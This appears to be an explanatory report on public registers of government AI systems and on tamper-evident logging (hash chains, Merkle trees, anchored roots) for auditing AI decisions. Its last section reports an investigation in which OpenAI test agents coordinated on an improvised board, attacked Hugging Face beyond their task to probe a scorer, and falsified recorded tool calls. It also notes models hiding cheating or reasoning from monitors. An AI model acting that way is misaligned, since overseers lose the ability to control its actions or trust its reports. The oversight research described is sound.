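The standard already has a field for most of what an outsider would need to judge the invented department's assistant. The difficulty is that a vague entry also fills the field. The figures here are invented:

| Field | An entry that fills the form | An entry that someone could check |
|---|---|---|
| Model | "A large language model" | Supplier, model, version and date of the last change |
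| Scale | "In daily use" | 400,000 applications a year, of which it flags 20,000 |
| Performance | "Three times better than random checks" | Caseworkers find a problem in 30% of flagged applications and 10% of a random sample |
| Fairness | "Minimal concerns" | Rates of flags and of mistaken flags for each group, and a list of groups not tested |
| Human review | "A human always decides" | What the caseworker sees, and how often she overrules a flag |
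| Appeals | "The standard process applies" | Whether decision letters mention the assistant, and how to challenge a flag |

Both performance entries are true of the same assistant, but a reader needs the fuller entries to calculate that it wrongly flags 14,000 people a year. Most of these details would be of little use to a fraudster, but the model's name could help, because anyone can buy access to a commercial model and try different wordings on it. The department might reasonably withhold the name from the public and give it to an auditor.

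### How much the UK register covers

In March 2024 the register held seven records. That month the National Audit Office's *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024) reported that the government bodies answering its survey had deployed 74 uses of AI. Only 8 of 32 bodies said they always or usually complied with the standard. Some of the 74 uses would have been outside the standard's scope, but probably not nine-tenths of them.

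The register then grew quickly. A parliamentary committee counted 33 records in January 2025, according to LBC's *Out-of-date government IT systems ‘hampering public sector adoption of AI’*. The government blog post *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (Data in Government, 2025) reported 59 in May, and Trendall counted 125 by April 2026.

The newest figure is 136 records from 73 public bodies, from Tesseract's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI*, an undated and unofficial harvest of the site. This count may be unreliable because it includes only six records from DWP, while Trendall had counted 12.

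Nobody knows how many systems are in use, so these counts cannot be turned into a coverage rate. The minister who answered the question in February 2026 said that no single mandatory process counts them. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the register, comes closest to claiming completeness. Its *Working in the open* reports that by the end of 2025 departments had published records for every in-scope tool identified as of March 2025, and describes the result as a full picture of central government's use of data and algorithms.

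GDS can show that departments published what they had said they would publish, which is a large improvement on 2024, but it can't show that the register is complete. The departments drew up the list of tools themselves, so any they overlooked or judged out of scope are missing from both the list and the register. The target also left out the departments' agencies and anything adopted after March 2025.

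### Registers elsewhere

The Dutch government launched its register in 2022. In 2024 the national auditor compared it with a separate list, which the UK has not done systematically. The auditor asked 70 central government organisations which AI systems they used or had used, and all of them replied, according to its full report, the Algemene Rekenkamer's *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid*. The English summary, the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), gives a total of 433 systems, only 5% of which were in the register.

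That 5% is about 22 systems. Many of the rest did not need an entry, since 167 of the 433 were still experimental. But even if all 22 were among the other 266, the register would cover only about 8% of those. The auditors also found that organisations had an incentive to classify their systems as low-risk.

This incentive affects the register too. The Dutch government told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that systems with no impact or a mainly indirect impact on citizens or businesses need not be registered. It also said that every ministry had promised to register at least its high-risk AI systems by the end of 2025. A ministry that classifies a system as low-risk therefore has less to do and less to disclose.

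By September 2025 the Dutch register held about 1,000 algorithms, according to the Ministerie van BZK's letter to parliament, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025). The register's growth doesn't show how many of the systems the auditors found missing have since been added, because it also covers simpler algorithms and other parts of government. The letter also discusses whether registration should become a legal duty. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has urged the government to invest in the register, and finds that smaller public bodies more often lag behind in managing AI.

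US law requires federal agencies to publish yearly inventories of their AI uses, with exceptions such as national security systems. But the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, reported in December 2023 that 15 of the 20 agencies with inventories had incomplete or inaccurate entries.

The EU's AI Act provides for a database of high-risk systems, such as those that assess eligibility for public benefits. Suppliers must register these systems, and public authorities must register their use of them, but private companies that use them generally need not. The Digital Omnibus, a law that amended the Act in July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules for these systems to 2 December 2027. Even then, entries on policing, migration and border control will go into a section closed to the public, and systems for critical infrastructure will be registered nationally.

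| Register | What belongs in it | Basis | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Central government tools that influence decisions or deal with the public | Policy | No count of systems in use |
| Netherlands | Algorithms that affect citizens or businesses | Policy, with promises from ministries | 5% of 433 AI systems registered in 2024 |
| United States | Federal agencies' uses of AI | Law | Errors or omissions at 15 of 20 agencies in 2023 |
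| EU | High-risk systems, and public bodies' use of them | Law, with high-risk rules from December 2027 | Policing and border entries closed to the public |

### What a missing entry means

Suppose a claimant thinks there is a 50% chance that her benefits office uses an algorithm to screen applications. She searches the register and finds nothing. If a share *c* of such systems have entries, the probability that the office uses one falls to (1 − *c*)/(2 − *c*), the same formula as for a test that finds no dangerous capability. With the Dutch coverage of 5%, the probability falls only to 49%, so she has learned almost nothing. With coverage of 90%, it would fall to 9%.

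To estimate *c*, someone needs a list of systems that doesn't come from the register. Government contracts are one source. If a researcher searches them and finds 40 tools in scope, 30 of which have records, coverage is about 75%. If the register holds 120 records, about 160 tools are then in use. Because the sample is small, the 95% Wilson interval for coverage is wide, from 60% to 86%, which puts the total between about 140 and 200.

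The estimate also assumes that tools found in contracts are as likely to have records as any others. In the UK they may be more likely to, because large spending requests prompt a question about the register. The researcher would then overestimate coverage and miss tools that departments had built themselves. The Universal Credit model, for example, involved no third party, according to its record, so a search of suppliers' contracts would probably have missed it.

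The model became public through the department's accounts instead. Public Law Project's *DWP accounts reveal algorithm used to stop Universal Credit payments* reported in July 2022 that the accounts for 2021–22 and a National Audit Office report had confirmed that the department used machine learning to detect benefit fraud. The register entry followed almost three and a half years later. For most of that time, a reader who trusted the register would have wrongly concluded that no such model existed.

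### Who uses registers, and what they find

Few claimants are likely to look up a record. The government consulted members of the public while designing the standard, and Open Government Partnership's *United Kingdom digital governance story* reports that people may not seek out this kind of information. Journalists, campaigners and members of parliament are more likely to read a record closely, as Trendall did when he compared the department's record with its letter to MPs and its fairness assessment.

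GDS says that in March 2026 it analysed published records to evaluate how well they increase public understanding and trust, but its progress page gives no results. Such an analysis could show whether the records are clear and complete. To measure their effect on trust, GDS would need to ask people who had read them and, ideally, compare their answers with those of people who had not. More trust is also not always the right result, since a reader who learns that a model wrongly flags older claimants should probably trust it less.

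Freedom of information requests have so far revealed more about the Universal Credit model than the register has. The Public Law Project used one to obtain an internal analysis before any record of the model existed. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that the analysis found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. A member of parliament then asked when the Department for Work and Pensions would publish a record. In April 2025, according to Parallel Parliament's *Department for Work and Pensions* (2025), a minister replied that the department was working to finalise it.

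The department also refused a request for information about the AI tools it intended to list on the register, on the ground that it planned to publish the information there later. The Information Commissioner rejected that argument on 24 September 2025 (ICO, *Department for Work and Pensions (DWP)*, 2025). *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK*, a University of Edinburgh study of requests to the department, found more generally that people who accept its standard refusals do not see the same information as those who complain to the Commissioner.

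Outsiders can also supply figures that a department has left out. The department withheld how often it uses the model, but *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, a summary by the campaign group Big Brother Watch of its own research, puts the number of people profiled in a year at around one million.

The Department for Work and Pensions has also published records for tools that read what claimants write. *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner* describes software that sorts claimants' letters by subject and lists people who may be at risk, such as from suicide or domestic violence. The Guardian's story about this system came about only through freedom of information requests, according to a blog post, *DWP AI*. *Urgent Journal Messages* describes a model that looks for similar risks in online messages. A charity that supports vulnerable claimants could use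 these records to ask how many urgent letters the software misses. To ask about the online messages, it would have to find a contact elsewhere, because the department entered "N/A" for the contact email in that record.

### Questions or form-filling

Supporters of registers argue that people cannot question a system they don't know about. An entry gives them the system's name, its purpose and the team responsible for it, which is enough to write a precise information request or put a question to a minister. Writing the entry may also help the department, because a manager who has to describe how staff review the tool's output may discover that nobody has decided how they should do it. The guidance recommends filling in a record even if the department can't publish any of it.

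Critics can answer that a department may treat completing the form as sufficient scrutiny. The Universal Credit record is good evidence for this view. It passed the central review with 17 fields withheld and no risks listed in the field for risks. Officials had spent years on the record, but Trendall found that it largely repeated information that was already public. The savings figure and the disparities instead came out through a parliamentary committee, information requests and a separate assessment.

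The evidence so far suggests that a register is better for finding out which systems exist than for assessing them. It is most useful for obscure tools, which no journalist is investigating. For these, even an entry with little detail is better than none. Departments have the most reason to write cautiously about controversial tools, so outsiders need powers to demand what departments leave out. The UK could provide some of those powers cheaply by letting people complain to the Information Commissioner about a field withheld from an entry, and by having the National Audit Office compare a sample of departments' systems with the register, as the Dutch auditors did.

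Neither change would help a claimant who has never heard of the register. Selman argues that people should be told when an automated tool has contributed to a decision about them, because they need to know this to use their rights. A sentence in the decision letter, with a link to the record, would reach those affected without their having to search the register.

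## How a tamper-evident log works

A claimant can learn from a decision letter that an automated tool contributed to the decision. If she disputes what the tool did, the evidence is in the department's own log, which the department could have edited after she complained. A tamper-evident log lets other people detect such an edit. It can't prevent one, because whoever controls the disk can overwrite its contents.

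### Hashes, signatures and chains

A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint, called a hash. SHA-256, which most recent systems of this kind use, always produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing one letter produces a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, or to work back from a hash to its input except by guessing.

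Replacing personal data with its hash doesn't necessarily keep it confidential. A century has only about 36,500 dates, so anyone who has the hash of a date of birth can hash every date and look for the match.

A digital signature shows who vouched for some data. The signer produces it with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. A signature on a log entry shows that someone with the department's key approved that text. But the department can sign a different text later, so a signature alone doesn't show that the entry is the original.

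The benefits department's log for 3 March might contain four entries about one application:

1. 09:14. The assistant reads application 5172.
2. 09:14. The assistant flags it because the stated income does not match the payslip.
3. 09:40. A caseworker opens the application.
4. 10:05. The caseworker refuses it.

In a hash chain, the department stores a hash with each entry, calculated from that entry and the previous hash:

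h(i) = H(h(i−1) ‖ entry i)

Here H is the hash function, ‖ joins two pieces of data, and h(0) is a fixed starting value, such as a row of zeros. So h(2) depends on entries 1 and 2, and h(4) depends on all four entries and their order.

### Altering one entry

To check the log, a reader recalculates each hash from the entry and the stored hash before it, then compares the result with the stored hash for that entry. Suppose that after the claimant complains, an official changes entry 2 to say that the assistant did not flag the application. Which checks fail depends on how many stored hashes the official also replaces:

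| What the official changes | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 | Entry 4 | Does h(4) match a copy held elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry 2 only | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes | Yes |
| Entry 2 and h(2) | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Yes |
| Entry 2, h(2) and h(3) | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails | Yes |
| Entry 2, h(2), h(3) and h(4) | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | No |

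Replacing h(2) makes the check on entry 2 pass but the check on entry 3 fail, because the stored h(3) was computed from the old h(2). Each further replacement moves the failure to the next entry. Once the official has replaced every hash through h(4), all the checks inside the log pass, and the change can be detected only by comparing the new h(4) with a copy of the original kept outside the official's control.

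*AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) describes a hash-chained log for AI workflows. Building a log of 100,000 events took about 39 microseconds per event, so an operator could rebuild the whole log in about four seconds.

Nakrani also tested 2,000 logs after editing, moving, deleting or inserting an event in each, and verification detected every change. But these tests cannot have covered the case where an operator recalculates all the later hashes, because the altered log would have passed verification. Nakrani acknowledges this gap and leaves the remedy, keeping an outside copy of the latest hash, to future work.

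### Lodging the latest hash elsewhere

The department could send its latest hash to the national auditor every midnight. The hash is only 32 bytes long, but it covers every entry so far. If the log later matches the hash that the auditor received on 3 March, this proves that:

- the entries it covers existed, in this order, by midnight on 3 March; and
- nobody has changed them since.

The proof holds only if the hash function is still secure and the auditor is honest about what it received and when. It doesn't show that the entries are true, or that they include everything that happened. It also doesn't show that the assistant flagged the application at 09:14, because that time came from the department's own clock, and the department could have written all four entries at 23:59.

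Computer scientists call lodging a hash outside the operator's control "anchoring". Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, a September paper on logs for AI agents, compare several ways of doing it. The main choices are:

| Where the hash goes | What a reader has to trust |
|---|---|
| An agreed auditor | The auditor keeps the hash and does not collude |
| A timestamping authority, which signs the hash and the time | The authority and its key |
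| A public log | The log's operator, or the people who check it |
| A public blockchain | The chain keeps running and nobody can rewrite it |

Bindschaedler and colleagues favour a blockchain when the parties to a dispute never agreed on an intermediary, for example, when one company's agent gives a task to another company's agent and something goes wrong. They accept that a timestamping authority or a public log may be cheaper and simpler when the parties have agreed on an intermediary. A claimant and a benefits department would probably both trust the national auditor, so they would gain little from a blockchain.

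Someone still has to keep the log, no matter who holds the hash. If the department loses the log, the hash shows that it existed but can't be used to recover its contents.

### Proving one entry with a Merkle tree

A chain is awkward to use when the claimant wants to check only one entry. To connect entry 2 to the lodged hash, she has to work forward through every later entry, so the department has to supply them all. There may be millions, and most would concern other people's benefits.

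In a Merkle tree, the department hashes each entry separately, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash, the root, is left. For the four entries:

```
          R
        /   \
       p     q
      / \   / \
     a   b c   d
     1   2 3   4
```

Here a, b, c and d are the hashes of the four entries, p = H(a ‖ b), q = H(c ‖ d), and the root is R = H(p ‖ q). The department lodges R. To prove that entry 2 is in the log, it gives the claimant the entry and an inclusion proof, which consists of a and q. She then:

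1. hashes entry 2 to get b;
2. hashes a and b together to get p; and
3. hashes p and q together, and compares the result with the lodged R.

If the department had changed entry 2, she would get a different b, a different p and a root that did not match. Doubling the size of the log adds one hash to the proof. A proof for a log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, because 2²⁰ is just over a million.

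*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) compares a hash chain with its proposed tree on a log of 80 million events. Proving that a randomly chosen event was in the log would take 40 million hashes on average, or about 800 MB, with the chain and about 3 KB with the tree.

The claimant also does not see anyone else's entries, but she does see a, the hash of entry 1. If that entry were about someone else and had predictable wording, she might guess the text and check her guess against the hash. Adding a random number to each entry before hashing it prevents this.

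An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log, but not whether the log contains other entries about the same person. Crosby and Wallach solve this by labelling each branch of the tree with a summary of the entries below it, such as whether any of them is a flag, and including the label in the hash. If the claimant asks for every flag on her file, the department can leave out branches with no matching entries, and she can check from their labels that they contain none. This works only if the department's software labelled the entries correctly when it added them.

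### Comparing the log on two dates

The tree also lets a reader check that the department has only added to its log. The best-known system of this kind is Certificate Transparency, a set of public logs of the certificates that browsers use to confirm a website's identity. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) specifies how it works. The document has experimental status at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet.

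The log's operator periodically publishes a signed tree head, a signed statement of the current root and the number of entries. A reader who has kept an old head can ask for a consistency proof, which links it to a new one. When the benefits log grows from four entries to seven, the new root is:

R₇ = H(R₄ ‖ s)

where s is a hash that covers entries 5 to 7. The department supplies s, and the reader combines it with the R₄ she kept. If the result matches the new root, the first four entries are unchanged. An official who had altered entry 2 would need to find a value of s that still produced the new root from the old R₄, which nobody knows how to do.

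The proof is this short because four is a power of two. A proof that covers growth from three entries to seven takes four hashes. For a log of a million entries, the specification's upper limit is 21 hashes.

To check that a log has not been altered, a reader needs an earlier head to compare it with. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019) describes the guarantee as covering an earlier log that the client has "observed and remembered". A claimant who first asks for proof after her complaint will have no earlier head of her own and will need one from an outsider who kept it.

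### False and missing entries

If entry 3 records that a caseworker opened the application but she never did, every hash will still match. The main remedy is evidence from someone else who took part in the event. For example, the caseworker can sign her decisions with a key that the assistant cannot use. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend a signature that ties the person approving an action to that specific action, rather than a line of text saying someone approved it. The caseworker could still sign without reading the file.

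Events that never reach the log are harder to deal with. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals because their recorder cannot capture an action that bypasses it. Serial numbers expose a missing event only if it received a number before it disappeared. A count kept outside the log can show that other events are missing. If the model's supplier billed the department for 1,000 requests and the log contains 950, someone should look for the other 50, though the count won't show what they were.

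A stronger remedy is to make unlogged actions useless. Certificate Transparency is designed so that browsers can eventually refuse any certificate that isn't in a log, which would force the companies issuing certificates to log them. Similarly, the benefits department's payment system could reject any decision without proof that it is in the log. The department could still hide actions that don't need the payment system, such as running an application through the assistant five times and logging only the last result.

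A crash can also erase an event if the software reports a decision before its log entry reaches the disk. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, August 2026) addresses this with signed receipts. Each receipt identifies the request and the record and indicates whether the record had reached durable storage when the receipt was issued. A claimant with a receipt can later ask the department to produce the record and its inclusion proof. If the department can't, the receipt is evidence that something is missing. This helps only people who were given receipts and kept them.

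### Changes to the newest entries

Until the department lodges a hash, it can rewrite the entries that the hash would cover. With one lodging each midnight, it could alter the 10:05 refusal for almost 14 hours. Lodging more often shortens this period but costs more. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate the cost of lodging roots for 100,000 events on Ethereum, a public blockchain, and on a cheaper network built on top of it:

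| Events per root | Time open to changes, at one event a second | Cost on Ethereum | Cost on the cheaper network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

They measured the computing used by 100 transactions on a test network, then assumed a price for it, so real fees could be much higher or lower. On their assumptions, the cheaper option, lodging a root after every 100 entries, would cost the benefits department about $37 a year if it handles 400,000 applications a year and makes four entries for each.

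Whatever the schedule, the department can delay lodging a root while it decides what the log should say, so someone outside has to notice that the root is late and ask why. Even if every root is on time, the department can still change entries made since the last one.

Removing the latest entries is easier than altering old ones. If the official deletes entry 4, the first three still form a valid chain. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested edits and deletions at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events, and a chain alone caught nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed both changes to the final event because there was no later hash to check that event against. The 90% detection rate depends on the positions they chose, and a chain would almost always have caught an edit to a random event. Deleting the last 500 events together would also leave a valid chain.

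Anyone with an outside copy of the latest root and the number of entries can detect the removal of any entry the copy covers. Adding a closing entry at the end of each day also helps, because a log without one is clearly incomplete. But a software crash also leaves the log incomplete, so the official could blame the missing entries on that.

### Two versions of one log

The department could also keep two logs, showing the auditor one in which the assistant flagged application 5172 and the claimant another in which it did not. Each log would pass every internal check. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' tests, the researchers detected conflicting versions only when they compared them with externally stored roots. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest operator could do this with a Certificate Transparency log. They conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party,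 and they leave remedies out of their specification.

Readers can catch conflicting versions of the log by comparing the tree heads they have received. In Crosby and Wallach's design, each user immediately passes new signed roots to auditors. A witness, an outside party that keeps the latest tree head, can make the comparison routinely. It countersigns a new head only after checking a consistency proof between the old head and the new one. If the department signs two heads with the same number of entries but different roots, its signatures are evidence against it.

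This protection works only if at least one honest auditor or witness sees the conflicting heads. Readers also have to know which log is official, since the department could run another under a different name.

Checking a random sample of heads is more likely to catch repeated tampering than a single change. If auditors check 5% of the heads, an operator who tampers with 100 of them has about a 0.6% chance of escaping detection, while one who tampers with a single head has a 95% chance of escaping. A claimant who cares about one entry should therefore ask for its proof herself.

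### Stolen keys

Someone who steals the department's signing key can sign a false version of the log. Roots that the department lodged before the theft would still reveal any change to the entries they cover. But outsiders might accept false new entries until the department discovers the theft and withdraws the key.

Schneier and Kelsey's *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998) describes a way to protect old entries even on a machine that is rarely in contact with anyone outside. The logging machine replaces its key after every entry:

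1. The machine shares a secret starting key, A(1), with a trusted machine elsewhere, which could belong to the auditor.
2. For each entry, it uses the current key and the chain's latest hash to calculate an authentication code, which nobody can produce without the key.
3. It replaces the key with its hash, A(i+1) = H(A(i)), and erases the old one.

An intruder who arrives after entry 4 finds only A(5). He can't forge entry 2 because he would need A(2), and he can't run the hash function backwards to get it. The auditor, who has A(1), can calculate every later key and check every code. The intruder can delete old entries but cannot replace them, so the auditor will notice the loss when the machine next makes contact. Each entry also has its own encryption key, so the intruder can't read entries written before he arrived.

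If the intruder breaks in after the machine writes entry 4 but before it replaces the key, he can forge that entry. Once he controls the machine, he can also make it log anything he likes. Schneier and Kelsey note that no security measure can protect entries written after he takes control.

The method also depends on the machine erasing its old keys. A department that planned to rewrite its log could save a copy of A(1) on the first day. The claimant's main worry is the department itself, so a lodged root protects her better than changing keys. The auditor could also forge the codes, because it checks them with the same keys. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) uses public-key cryptography so that people can verify the log without being able to write to it.

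### What it costs

The hashing is cheap. The systems below ran on different machines and recorded different things, so the figures show only rough orders of magnitude.

| System | Work done for each event | Measured speed |
|---|---|---|
| Crosby and Wallach | Adds it to a tree and signs the new root | 1,750 events a second on one processor core |
| Nakrani | Adds it to a chain | 22 microseconds an event |
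| Bindschaedler and colleagues | Adds it to a chain, with a tree and a root for every 100 events | 48 microseconds (median) |
| Beshane, without waiting for the disk | Writes a record and signs a receipt | 142 microseconds (median); 27,193 requests a second |
| Beshane, waiting for the disk | The same, once the disk confirms the record | 16 milliseconds (median); about 242 requests a second |

Bindschaedler and colleagues' full system took 48 microseconds per event, compared with 20 for plain logging, and used 512 bytes instead of 272. About one event in 100 took much longer, up to around 30 milliseconds, because the system was sealing a batch and signing a transaction. Most of their workload was artificial, but a replay of 38 events from five real coding sessions showed a similar pattern. A language model often takes hundreds of milliseconds to respond, so few users would notice a delay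 of 48 microseconds.

Waiting for the disk is much slower. In Beshane's tests on an Apple M4 Pro, it cut the number of requests per second by a factor of about 112. Using more parallel workers didn't help, because the records had to go into a single order and each worker waited its turn. The typical wait rose from about 4 milliseconds with one worker to 32 with eight. (Beshane rebuilt the system from scratch because the prototype released with an earlier paper did not reproduce that paper's performance claims.)

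Even the slow setting, at 242 requests a second, would be fast enough for the benefits department. If the department used its assistant a million times a day and made four log entries each time, it would record about 46 entries a second on average. The department would therefore have little reason to issue receipts for records that a crash could erase.

Beshane also notes that, even with receipts, someone who controls the signing key can keep two versions of the history or suppress records that are not yet in a signed batch. A receipt also doesn't show that the model ran as described. Showing that requires evidence that binds the log to a particular model.

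### A draft format for AI agents

Logs from different suppliers are hard to compare if each supplier records different things in its own format. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common format, partly with the EU AI Act's record-keeping rules in mind. It is an individual draft submitted to the IETF in March 2026, not a standard, and no IETF working group had adopted it. The first version was set to expire on 29 September 2026.

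Each record has 11 compulsory fields, including the time, the agent and its software version, the type of action, the outcome and the hash of the previous record. The actions include calling a tool, making a decision and passing a case to a human. Several fields that would matter to the claimant are optional, so a log could follow the format and still omit, for example, the name of the language model, the hash of the input, or whether a human overruled the agent.

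To protect privacy, the draft also forbids storing raw inputs and outputs in the records, so the department would have to keep the application text in a separate system. If the department recorded the optional input hash, the claimant could use it to check that the text was unchanged, but not to recover the text.

Sharif recommends, but does not require, storing a hash of each session in a separate system that allows only additions. Signatures are also optional. An operator could therefore follow every requirement and still rewrite the whole log undetected.

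Under the draft, when someone uses their legal right to have personal data erased, the operator replaces the record with a "tombstone" that gives the date and reason for the deletion and keeps the original record's hash. The next record in the chain no longer matches the tombstone, but software that checks the log accepts the mismatch because of the saved hash. That hash does not cover the reason for the deletion, so an official could replace an embarrassing record with a tombstone and falsely say that the claimant had asked for erasure. Readers would see that a record was gone, but they would need evidence from outside the chain, such as the claimant's request, to check why.

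Bindschaedler and colleagues store the content of each event encrypted outside the chain and keep only its hash and basic details inside. To erase the content, the operator destroys the keys needed to read it. The chain stays intact because every hash still matches. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that this satisfies data protection law, since compliance may depend on whether the remaining details still identify someone.

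## What the logs of AI systems record and what investigations learned from them

A tamper-evident log preserves only what the department put in it. The four entries for application 5172 show that the assistant flagged the file for a mismatch between the stated income and the payslip. They don't show whether the two figures differed, so the claimant needs a fuller record to find out whether the flag was a mistake.

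### What it takes to reconstruct one decision

The right-hand column lists invented faults that an investigator could find only if the department had kept the item on the left.

| Item | A fault it could reveal |
|---|---|
| The input, as the applicant sent it and as the model received it | The scan was clear, but the text-reading software turned £1,340 into £7,340 |
| Documents the assistant looked up | It used last year's income limit |
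| Exact model version and full prompt | The supplier had updated the model the night before |
| Settings, such as randomness and maximum length | The application was too long, so the last page was cut off |
| Calls to other software, with the replies | A query to the tax database failed, and the assistant treated the blank reply as zero income |
| The complete output | The assistant expressed doubt, but the caseworker's screen showed only the flag |
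| What the human did | The caseworker refused the application without opening the payslip |

A link in a log to the department's guidance will lead to the current version, so the log needs a copy of the text the assistant used. Suppliers often sell a model under a general name that points to the newest version, and a log with only that name won't show which version produced the answer.

Full records rarely take too much storage to keep. If each one takes 200 kilobytes, the records of 400,000 applications a year would take 80 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory card.

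### Why a rerun may give a different answer

Even with all of this, the department might not get the same output by running the application again. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token and usually picks one partly at random. The department can fix the random numbers, or make the model always take the likeliest token, but small numerical differences remain because computers round as they add, so the order of addition can affect the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) to 0.6. A server that handles many requests together may add the same numbers in a different order each time. If two tokens are almost tied, the difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the output depends on that choice.

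In *Audita*, a paper on investigating accidents that involve several AI agents, Du and Chen (2026) got exact reruns only when they fixed the model's weights, the random seeds and the versions of all the tools, and ran one request at a time on an otherwise idle server. A department that buys access to a commercial model controls none of these conditions, and its supplier may have withdrawn the old version by the time anyone complains.

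With such a model, an investigator can still repeat the run many times and count how often each result occurs. Suppose the assistant flags application 5172 in 70 of 100 reruns. The assistant was then likely to flag it, with a 95% interval of about 60% to 78%. If the investigator corrects the misread payslip and the assistant flags the application in only 5 of 100 reruns, the misreading was probably the main cause of the flags. Neither result establishes exactly what happened on 3 March, so the department has to store the original output and can't rely on regenerating it.

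### What a model's written reasoning is evidence of

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a log can store it. The log is good evidence of what the model wrote, but the written reasoning may leave out whatever changed the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet switched to the hinted answer, it mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. AISI found in 2026 that newer models often cheated on its tests without mentioning it in their reasoning.

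If an AI assistant wrote that it flagged a claimant because of her payslip, an investigator should treat that explanation as a lead, since her foreign address might have caused the flag instead. Rerunning the application many times with only the address changed would be a better test than rereading the explanation.

### What EU law requires

Three articles of the EU's AI Act deal with the logs of high-risk systems such as the benefits assistant.

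- Article 12 requires that the system can automatically record events throughout its lifetime. The events must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it performs in use.
- Article 19 requires the provider, meaning whoever developed the system or had it developed and supplies it under its own name, to keep the logs under its control. The period must suit the system's purpose and be at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.
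- Article 26 puts the same duty on the deployer for the logs under its control.

The invented department built its own assistant, so it would probably be both provider and deployer. The company that supplied the underlying model may keep its own record of every request, but these articles probably would not require it to. The department would have to require that record in the contract.

Article 12 sets minimum contents only for the logs of certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Those logs must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result. No such list exists for a benefits assistant, so a department could argue that a log of times and error codes was enough, even though the claimant could answer almost none of her questions from it. The three articles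 also don't require logging that makes tampering detectable, or give her a right to see the logs. Keeping the logs for six months may not be long enough if she appeals late or a tribunal is slow.

Like the other high-risk rules, these duties will take effect on 2 December 2027 for the benefits assistant and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. An international standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, could settle more of the detail, but it was still a draft in 2025.

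### Privacy and deletion

The more complete a log is, the more harm it can do if it leaks. A benefits application may describe someone's health, debts and family, and a complete log holds a second copy of all of it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. It also lets people ask for their data to be erased, with exceptions where another law requires the data or someone needs it for a legal claim. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs does not apply where data protection law provides otherwise.

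A claimant may want the department to hold as little about her as possible until it refuses her application, and may then need the full record. A sensible compromise would be to keep times, model versions and hashes for years, keep the application text until the deadline for appeals has passed, and suspend deletion as soon as someone complains. Bindschaedler and colleagues' method, which erases content by destroying its encryption keys, would remove the text and leave the rest of the log intact.

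Staff have privacy interests too. A record of how long each caseworker looked at a file would help show whether human review was real, but managers could also use it to push people to work faster. The department would have to decide in advance who may read the record and for what purpose. Otherwise, caseworkers will learn to leave files open to make their reviews look longer.

### What the Hugging Face records established

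The investigators of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face had far richer records than any benefits office will have. OpenAI had been testing two models on hacking tasks, and the agents running on them were supposed to be isolated from each other. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, spent six days at OpenAI going through the agents' records. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the two main sources were a copy of a message board that the agents had improvised in a shared software store, and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and written reasoning.

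| Finding | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,200 agents used the board, sending over 70,000 messages and files | The board | Agents also communicated in other places |
| About 700 joined the attack | The board and the transcripts | Some may have taken part only briefly |
| They mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked | Written reasoning | An AI model sorted the motives |
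| At least 96 transcripts contain falsified tool calls | The transcripts | Subtler falsification might not show |

The agents attacked Hugging Face to look for information about the scorer, which they believed would also read their transcripts to check how they had got their answers. OpenAI had never switched on such a check. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, but they had already worked out how to produce the answers. No outside observer could have worked out their motive from the attack alone, and it would have been natural to assume that they wanted to steal the answers.

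The agents also wrote openly that the attack was outside their task. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents tried to falsify their recorded actions but made little effort to falsify their reasoning, apparently because they didn't expect the scorer to read it. The reasoning may therefore be more candid than usual. Future investigators can't rely on such candor, since GPT-6 Astra wrote much less reasoning when OpenAI told it about a monitor.

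### How complete the records were

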